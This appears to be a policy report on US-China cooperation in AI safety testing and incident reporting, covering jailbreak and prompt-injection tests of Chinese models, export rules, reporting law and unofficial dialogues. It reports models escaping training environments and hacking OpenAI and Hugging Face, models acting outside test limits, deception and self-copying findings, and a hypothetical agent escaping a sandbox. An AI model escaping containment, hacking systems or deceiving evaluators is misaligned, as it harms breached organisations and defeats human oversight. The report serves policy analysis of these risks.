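These testers had different motives. Zhipu wants customers, Anthropic sells a competing model and had just accused Zhipu of copying from Claude, and Irregular's business is AI security. The Japanese institute has no such commercial interest and got the same result as Zhipu, so the finding about ability is reliable.

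The evidence on safeguards is less balanced. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic chose the techniques and the comparison, but CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

### What safeguard tests measure

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When testers asked it to develop attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either. A request to attack a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from someone testing their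 own software, so training a model to refuse will always stop attackers who reveal their purpose more easily than those who hide it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured how readily the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that the model's refusals are weak, but it does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

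CAISI also tested whether a malicious instruction hidden in an email, calendar entry or document could take control of GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but fewer than against American closed models.

The test conditions favoured American companies. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their makers add, and the Chinese models without any, as they would run if downloaded. This is the right way to measure the risk from a download, but it is a weaker measure of how careful the companies are, since Zhipu may filter requests on its own service, which CAISI did not use.

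### A think tank's assessment of seven developers

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers more developers than any government test. Remler drew on public benchmarks, companies' documents, threat reports and accounts of how people use the models, and ran no tests himself. The main text covers Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, but the summary wrongly lists Baidu instead of ByteDance.

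Remler, an American security analyst, judged that early 2026 Chinese models could help with separate steps of a cyberattack but still needed human guidance for complex ones. He expected this to change within the year, and was proved right a month after he published, when Kimi K3 completed a network attack. Some of his hacking scores come from standardised tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

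Remler's most worrying biology evidence is a drop in refusals. On one benchmark of harmful questions, Tencent's Hunyuan models refused 98 per cent before a new release and 6 per cent after it. Refusals fell from 96 to 7 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao and from 34 to under 1 per cent for MiniMax's models. They recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop, and Remler infers that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores. If he is right, publishing outside tests changes what companies do, which is a good reason to publish more of them.

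Some of his conclusions go beyond his evidence. He writes that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks, but also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused most harmful biology questions. In his summary, he highlights CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That result is from 2025, and GLM-5.2 did far better.

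Remler set out to document risks that come from Communist Party rule. He mostly left aside dangers that any advanced model might pose, such as acting outside human control, which safety cooperation would address. His report is therefore better evidence on the weaknesses of Chinese models than on whether their makers could cooperate. He calls proposals to work with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety.

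### Tests of information control

CAISI has also measured how often Chinese models repeat the Party's talking points. It asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English. CAISI ran the models locally, so the results reflect the models' weights and not any filter on a company's app.

In Remler's summary of the results, models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 per cent in Chinese and 0.9 per cent in English, and an update four months later scored 25.7 and 15.9 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B around 14 per cent. Remler concludes that alignment with the Party grows with each new model. The figures show this only for the two versions of DeepSeek-R1, because the other two models come from different companies and cannot show a trend.

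A much smaller experiment by the China Media Project on Uyghur cultural programmes supports the same conclusion. Three Chinese chatbots gave official messages in varying amounts. The group has also analysed leaked data from a server linked to Baidu. It found instructions for a model to sort content into 38 categories for monitoring public opinion, with political, social and military topics as the highest priority. The data are evidence of how someone uses AI for censorship, not of how any chatbot answers.

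ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, two benchmarks built by Chinese academics, test whether a model can recognise text that is unsafe under Chinese rules. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on them than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that follows the Party line closely could pass a Chinese safety test but fail an American one, because the tests score some of the same behaviour in opposite ways.

Information control can also affect the security of the code a model writes. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics the Party considers sensitive. Foreign institutes that do not want to assess political content may still have a reason to test for this.

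### What Chinese evaluators have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models against its own risk framework in July 2025. In all seven areas, every model stayed out of the red zone, where developers should stop. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research beyond human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or copying themselves. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

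The hacking result is now out of date, since an open Chinese model can build complete attacks by itself. An update in February 2026 used harder hacking scenarios but left out biological and chemical weapons. Still, the laboratory's caution about weapons is similar to that of foreign testers. It also looked at deception and self-copying, which CAISI's published tests of Chinese models do not cover.

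The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, built the ForesightSafety Bench and has used it to test more than twenty models. Its 94 risk categories range from ordinary harmful content to agents acting on their own, robots, scientific research and threats to human survival. This breadth makes it useful for finding a model's weak areas, but The Last Ones is a better test of how far a model could get with a real attack.

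Chinese evaluators also publish less about individual companies. Remler notes that CAICT, which runs the industry's safety pledge, releases brief results without naming the models. A foreign institute can't compare its findings with a score for an unnamed model, so Chinese evaluators would have to name models before anyone could recognise their tests.

### Levels of access

Evaluators can have four levels of access to a model. The lowest is an API, through which they send questions to the developer's servers. With downloaded weights, they can run the model themselves, examine its internal workings and retrain it to remove refusals. A pre-release checkpoint lets them find problems while the developer can still fix them before release. Training details, such as the data and the methods used to shape behaviour, help them understand why a model acts as it does and where to look for hidden faults.

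The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss, which is a reason to want the highest level of access. A model could, for example, write insecure code only when a rare phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find the fault by questioning the model, but they might find its cause in the training data. The same is true of models from any country.

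| Access | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Available; testers' questions reach its servers | Available; US testers may need a licence to send unpublished hacking tests | Available; the only way to test its closed Qwen models | Adds little, as most models are open |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Open Qwen models only | Yes |
| Checkpoint before release | Register the export now; probably a licence under the draft catalogue | The same, and US rules limit what testers can share in return | The same, but a simpler licence for its own cloud abroad | Few models large or strong enough for the draft rules |
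| Training details | Methods partly published; staff may hold state secrets | Unpublished know-how could need a licence | Unpublished know-how could need a licence | Easiest to share, unless the data are sensitive |

Chinese export rules are the main obstacle to sending a model checkpoint abroad, because getting an ordinary licence could take longer than the model's release schedule allows.

A private API would avoid much of this, because the draft rules on exporting models do not cover API calls. DeepSeek could keep an unreleased model on its servers in China, switch off the model's filters and let a few foreign testers use it. CAISI tests American companies' models in much the same way. Testers would have to trust that the model behind the API was the one the company planned to release, and Remler notes that users have no technical means of checking. If the company later published the weights,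 testers could check by repeating some of the tests on them.

For Zhipu, American rules matter as much as Chinese ones. The company already gives outsiders access before release through an early-access scheme for GLM-5.3, which Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen likened to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Zhipu's red-team partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. An American laboratory could receive the same access, but the Entity List would limit the tests it could bring. The House committee also devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, which makes any American licence harder to defend politically.

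Of the three companies, Alibaba is legally the easiest for American testers to work with before a model is released, because the Section 1260H list does not restrict test methods and the draft Chinese rules favour its own clouds abroad. Testers from several countries could use an unreleased Qwen model running in Alibaba's Singapore data centre. Alibaba would still have to be willing, and it published little about its models' dangerous abilities even when the models were open.

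Shanghai AI Laboratory could share the most about its own models, but foreign testers would learn the least from them because companies make the stronger ones. The laboratory is therefore more useful as a tester than as a supplier of models to test.

### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI did not need Zhipu's cooperation to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and confirmed that its copy worked by reproducing two of the company's published scores. Foreign institutes therefore have better access to the weights of Chinese models than Chinese institutes have to those of the best American models, which are not public.

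Such a test still isn't cooperation, because the developer has no duty to respond to the findings, explain a strange result or fix a weakness. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Zhipu released the weights, when anyone could already have downloaded them. Findings published after release can warn defenders and influence the next model, but they can't change the copies already downloaded.

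Tests that a developer did not request can still help lead to shared evaluations. They give both sides results to discuss, and a company that disputes the results has a reason to talk. The closest case was Kimi K3 in July, when outside results appeared four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. If Moonshot had agreed to consider those results before releasing the model, the testing would have been a shared evaluation in practice.

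### Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best equipped of the Chinese institutes to run joint tests. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, argues that its engineers learned how to test large models by building them. They know how to handle checkpoints and internal data, and how a benchmark loses value when its questions leak into training data. The laboratory's OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan to test models and agents throughout their development.

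Its independence is more doubtful. Triolo describes the laboratory as a model developer, a government-supported institute and a commercial operation. A company that gave it an unreleased model would be showing its work to a competitor. Moonshot might reasonably refuse, although the laboratory's models are no longer close rivals to Kimi. Official backing helps with foreign contacts, but it could make the laboratory's staff reluctant to publish a damaging result about a national champion.

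Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has a legal right to demand access to models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. This alone would not disqualify it as an evaluator, because foreign institutes also depend heavily on developers' agreement. However, UK AISI does not train competing models, which makes it easier for companies to agree to its tests.

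The laboratory could reduce the conflict by testing on the developer's own machines and keeping no copy of the model. It could also supply only the tests and leave the hosting to another institute. Both arrangements would need companies to agree but would not need a new law.

### The division of work within CnAISDA

No other Chinese body has both the laboratory's skills and the power that the laboratory lacks. CnAISDA is a network whose members do different jobs. The Shanghai laboratory does much of the technical testing. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international testing standards and on ways to measure how mature a company's safety work is. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing defines which extreme risks deserve testing. CAICT contributes industry standards and runs its own tests.

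Triolo thinks this reflects how Beijing governs other strategic technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping institutions. The arrangement helps foreigners, who can discuss hacking tests with engineers in Shanghai and definitions of risk with scholars in Beijing, but nobody in the network can make a developer take part. The Cyberspace Administration can demand information about training data and algorithms, but its pass marks are for content. The Chinese institutions with the skill to test for dangerous abilities are therefore separate from those with the authority to require such tests.

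The government could require developers to give Shanghai AI Laboratory or a new body access to their strongest models before release. Triolo treats an independent national evaluator as the next step for the network. Such a body would be a better counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, provided it could publish results about named models.

### Shared tests and mutual recognition

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. A session on cooperation produced a more practical idea, in which countries would keep their own laws but use some of the same tests and recognise each other's results. A developer could then show a foreign regulator a Chinese test report, much as courts can enforce judgments from countries with different laws.

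Recognition depends on two testers getting the same result from the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, which is close enough to support the same conclusion. But CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. An agreement would therefore have to specify the exact model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget.

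ExploitBench is a sensible place to start because it is public, so testers can share it with Zhipu without an American licence. CAISI has rebuilt it in Inspect, which Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses. Developers can train on a public test, though, so it becomes less useful over time. Private tests stay useful for longer, but sending hacking tasks across borders could break American rules, and perhaps Chinese ones once the draft controls on vulnerability-finding technology take effect.

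Each institute could instead keep its own tasks private, run them on the same open model and publish only the scores. If CAISI, UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory all found that GLM-5.3 was twice as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, each could trust the direction of the result without seeing the others' tasks. Including an American open model would make the exercise less one-sided and give the Chinese side something to gain.

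Graylin supports a jointly recognised set of tests because it would let each side check the other without relying on trust. He expects proposals about misuse by criminals or terrorists to be better received in China than proposals about losing control of AI. Sceptics he cites worry that joint work could legitimise Chinese content rules. Recognising only tests for specific harms, such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons, would address much of that objection.

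A draft NIST guide offers a small opening for cooperation between American and Chinese testers. It covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Because the draft is public, American export rules don't prevent Chinese institutes from using it. If Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zeng Yi's institute sent comments, the two countries' testers would have a method in common before their governments had signed any agreement.

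## Dialogues, incident reporting and what participants say

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in 2024. By late 2026 their governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither gives companies a formal role. Chinese developers have had more direct contact with foreigners at unofficial meetings, where universities and state institutes usually outnumber them.

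### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai. The two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the delegations. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The CAC, the planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which deal with AI developers directly, had supporting roles. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States.

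The two governments published separate accounts of the talks rather than a joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, said afterwards that the United States would not negotiate its technology protections at such talks (The Washington Times, 2024). In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that applies to armed forces and places no obligations on AI developers.

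Talks resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet announced it. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors.

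The two governments also wanted to discuss different things. In September, Nikkei Asia's sources said Washington's priority was to curb AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted to reopen the question of chip controls, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

### The September agreement

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Their teams discussed AI as part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although it was only the first since Trump returned to office. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking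 AI guardrails*).

Economic officials were now leading the talks, which could help or hinder work on safety. China's commerce ministry knows the leading developers, since it drafted the export catalogue and registers their foreign releases. But officials who also negotiate over chips and tariffs may be tempted to trade progress on safety for concessions elsewhere.

Both governments announced the same outcomes from the summit of 23–25 September: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. They used different names for the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt. Xinhua's short bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), refers only to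 artificial intelligence. The difference would matter if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful systems, because the channel might then leave out accidents with ordinary models.

Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American proposal covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

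Both governments soon played down how far the agreement went. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had adopted Washington's narrower approach to AI governance. According to Sputnik, he replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

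### The November exchange in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the official statements, this comes closest to a shared evaluation, but the exchange would cover methods, and neither government has offered the other access to a model.

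A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global AI rules. They left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech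 disputes linger* (2026).

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement is known only from his remarks. It is unclear whether technical officials met separately in Shenzhen. Such a meeting would be a better sign of a working dialogue than anything the presidents said.

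### Do companies have a role?

The official texts from May and September mention only governments, but American developers have informal influence. Bessent described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as good partners of the US government. The day before the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, which would follow smaller agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting.

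Chinese developers deal with the commerce ministry, which consulted several of them before drafting the export controls. They could use the same contacts to suggest what should count as an incident or which tests to discuss, but neither they nor the ministry has announced any such suggestions. A Chinese company's influence on the dialogue therefore depends on whether officials choose to consult it.

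### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed what such a channel might have to handle. A group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Hugging Face's staff first asked closed American models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the staff then defended the site with an open model from China. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues, identifies the model as Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

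An American company's defenders thus relied on a Chinese model to stop an American one. Chinese developers also depend on Hugging Face to distribute their models abroad, so they had good reason to want early warning of an intrusion there.

None of this required Zhipu's agreement, and the company's place on the US Entity List did not prevent the download. If GLM-5.2 had been available only through Zhipu's servers, Hugging Face would have had to send details of a live attack to a Chinese company, which could have refused to help.

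The case also complicates the tests of safeguards, in which GLM-5.2's readiness to develop attacks had counted as a weakness. That readiness is useful to attackers, but also to defenders in an emergency. Delangue concluded that open models make everyone safer, a view that suits his company, whose business is hosting them. Closed developers could also help defenders by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models before an emergency.

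Other models have got out of control as well. The German Marshall Fund article reports that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later acted outside the limits of safety tests. Under Bessent's proposal, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own country's models. Had it been in force in July, Washington would have had to consider warning Beijing.

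### What Chinese law requires operators to report

China has no general duty to report AI accidents as such. The closest equivalent is the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover events that damage networks, data or online services and harm the state, society or the economy. Reporting is required from the second-lowest of four severity levels, which includes incidents that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan or expose the personal information of more than a million people.

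| Operator | Reports to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a major bank's payment system | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour |
| Central Party and government departments and the bodies directly under them | Their department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
| Other network operators, including most AI developers | CAC office in their province | 4 hours |

For incidents at the two most severe levels, the office that receives the report must pass it to the central CAC within an hour, or within half an hour if it concerns critical infrastructure. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send basic facts first. It must submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

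Separate rules from 2021 require companies to report software flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Anyone who finds an unpublished flaw may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not tell any other foreign organisation. This rule matters for AI because models are now finding many flaws.

### Following an imagined incident at DeepSeek

Suppose DeepSeek is testing an unreleased coding agent. The agent uses an unknown flaw in a popular American program to leave its test environment, then breaks into servers at a Chinese bank and a company in Singapore before engineers stop it.

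The engineers can shut down the test, save the logs and alert their managers without asking anyone outside the company. Managers must then decide whether to report the incident to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. It is unclear how the measures apply when the worst damage is on someone else's network. A cautious company would report it anyway, because the bank may have to report it within an hour and officials punish concealment.

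DeepSeek could tell the American software maker about the flaw immediately. It could also warn the Singaporean company about the break-in, but not explain the unpublished flaw behind it. Sending the logs abroad would be harder because they might contain personal information, important data or state secrets. China's Data Security Law also requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

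The news would reach the American government through the new channel only if the CAC passed it to whichever ministry staffs the Chinese end. That ministry would then decide whether the incident threatened national security and whether to tell Washington, and DeepSeek could not force it to. An engineer could instead call someone at the British AI Security Institute and describe the failure in general terms. No published rule clearly requires approval for that call, but if some of what the engineer knows counts as a state secret, revealing it by mistake could lead to prosecution.

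### The same incident at a state laboratory

If the agent had escaped from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the laboratory would probably also have had four hours to report it, and would have reported to the CAC's Shanghai office. Local government led the laboratory's founding, so it does not fall under the two-hour rule for bodies directly under central departments. The deadline would have been one hour if officials had classed its computing centre as critical infrastructure.

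As a member of CnAISDA, the laboratory would know whom to contact abroad. However, its senior managers are more likely than DeepSeek's to count as public officials, and would probably need clearance from the bodies that supervise them. Those bodies could approve quickly because cooperation on safety is government policy, or refuse in order to avoid embarrassing a flagship state institution.

| Step | DeepSeek | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
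|---|---|---|
| Stop the test and inform managers | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Report within China | Probably required | Probably required |
| Tell the American software maker about the flaw | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tell a foreign institute about the unpublished flaw | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Send logs abroad | Depends on the data; approval probably needed | The same, plus internal clearance |
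| Describe the failure to a foreign institute | Unclear | Internal clearance probably needed |
| Alert Washington through the channel | Up to a ministry; which one is unclear | Up to a ministry; which one is unclear |

If engineers had caught the agent while it was still trying to leave the test environment, the near miss would have caused no damage and probably created no duty to report anything in China. Neither government would need to know. But near misses are among the most useful events to share, because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. A developer could publish a general account without the logs or the details of the flaw, as it might publish a research paper. DeepSeek already publishes technical work under its own name, so this would be easier for it than sending an alert through two governments.

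### Who attends unofficial meetings

Diplomats call meetings of private experts "Track 2" and meetings that officials join in a personal capacity "Track 1.5". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, lists both kinds of meeting, with industry and technical experts, among possible routes for contact.

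The best-known dialogues are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell began in October 2023. The first four meetings took place near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In their Venice statement that September, they called for governments to agree on how to handle emergencies, including how to report incidents.

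In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had quietly discussed AI risks with Chinese experts in Geneva the previous year.

| Meeting | Chinese companies | Chinese universities and institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks in Geneva, July and October 2023 | None of the largest developers | Tsinghua, other state-backed institutions |
| International Dialogues near Oxford, October 2023 | None among the signatories | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy |
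| UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023 (official) | Alibaba, Tencent | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy |
| International Dialogues in Beijing, March 2024 | Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI | Tsinghua, Peking University, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy |
| Workshops at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Major frontier developers, not named | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, Zeng Yi's institute, CAICT |

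Tsinghua is represented at almost every meeting. Among the developers, Zhipu has the longest public record, because its chief executive signed the Beijing statement and the company joined the Seoul commitments two months later. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in none of these lists, except possibly the last. This may be due more to the organisers' choices than to the companies' wishes, because academics usually invite other academics and both start-ups were little known abroad in 2023. Since 2026, their leading staff have probably also needed permission to travel.

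Signing a statement commits the individual more than their employer. ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, but the company has not joined the Seoul commitments. Two of the most regular participants, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy, are now on the US Entity List.

### What participants said in Shanghai

The best recent account of how people in Chinese AI talk about safety in private comes from Graylin's conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He met developers who treated safety as compliance, and people close to the regulators who told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information.

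Graylin thinks proposals on misuse would do better than proposals on loss of control, although he found that developers had relatively little interest in weapons misuse too. Cyber risk is probably still the strongest common ground.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. A leading AI safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Loke also saw an overlap with Western concerns in Xi's distinction between risks inside AI systems and risks outside them. Triolo and Graylin probably reached different views because they met different people. Graylin's findings on priorities came from developers and people near the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the safety institutes, where interest in loss of control is growing. Foreigners who want to discuss that risk will find more willing partners in the institutes than in the companies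 that train the strongest models.

Chinese participants told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Some said that AI diplomacy had no equivalent of Henry Kissinger, someone with standing in both capitals. American policy gave them reason for doubt, since Washington approved H200 sales in January and restricted the foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies in November. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) saw the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead.

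Americans have similar doubts about Beijing. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) notes that in 2024 China declined to sign a European convention on AI and human rights and to endorse a plan for responsible military AI that dozens of countries backed. The United States has a mixed record too, since neither country joined a follow-up declaration on military AI in early 2026.

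Graylin does not say how many interviews he held or name the people he spoke to, so his account is better evidence of common attitudes than of any one company's position. Leaders of Chinese developers told him that officials were not pressing them to close their models, even as Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions. Both accounts were partly right, since the later October draft restricted some exports but promised near-automatic approval for open releases.

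### The copying accusations

Anthropic had already made an accusation of copying before the one in its September 2026 misuse report. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" distillation of Claude, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, most of them by MiniMax. Wang, who reports the accusation, cites no reply from any of the three. Only Anthropic can see the records behind its count of exchanges, and its account of what the companies did with the answers is even harder to check.

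The February accusation named all three leading founder-controlled start-ups. It makes private cooperation between them and Anthropic harder, because Anthropic has reason to suspect their requests for access, and they have reason to suspect that Anthropic's safety concerns serve its business. Shared evaluations could also suffer, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can require thousands of questions, which can look a lot like distillation to the company that owns the model. A Chinese institute that wanted to test Claude would need an agreement covering its accounts, the number of questions and what it could do with the answers.

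### Whom should foreigners engage?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks the official dialogue should come first because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". He suggests that governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The imagined incident at DeepSeek supports his view in the case of alerts, because they cannot reach Washington through the channel without a ministry's decision.

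Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and an AI dialogue could likewise close just when tension made an accident most dangerous.

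One session at the Shanghai conference took as a model the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea, which set rules and signals for adversaries that did not trust each other. For AI, the equivalent would be a shared list of incident types, a standard report form and agreed thresholds for urgency. Companies could use the same form for their own records, even if only governments exchanged the reports.

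Officials alone may not understand what they are discussing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, after the mismatch in Geneva. It would limit talks to shared technical problems such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out chip controls and open-source policy. Beijing may not accept that limit, because it has been bringing up chip controls since 2024.

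Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggests discussing technical topics that don't require either side to restrain itself, such as how to test for loss of control, how to test models that recognise when they are being tested, and how to build test environments that models can't escape. After the summer's escapes, developers in both countries need better test environments. The engineers who know most about building them work at companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI. They could join an official delegation as advisers, which would give the Chinese engineers political cover and probably make it easier for them to get permission to travel.

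State institutes are the easiest partners to reach, and Triolo thinks China's are now mature enough for sustained technical work with foreign ones. They can discuss test methods and definitions, but they cannot speak for a company about its accidents. Foreigners would get closer to the facts by dealing with companies directly, but the law restricts what a Chinese company may disclose, and American competitors have trusted Chinese companies less since the accusations of copying.

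Some experts would sharply limit cooperation. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for it. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic. Remler goes further, arguing that proposals to cooperate ignore how the Party uses AI safety. Wang does not oppose talks, but warns that China promotes a model of AI governance in which states dominate and civil society has little role. Talks between governments alone could reinforce that model, which is one reason to keep scientists and independent groups involved.

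Others see talks as useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, argues that they show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but she also spoke of understanding those vulnerabilities well enough "to exploit" them. Chinese security officials who read that would have good reason to keep DeepSeek's engineers at home and send diplomats instead.
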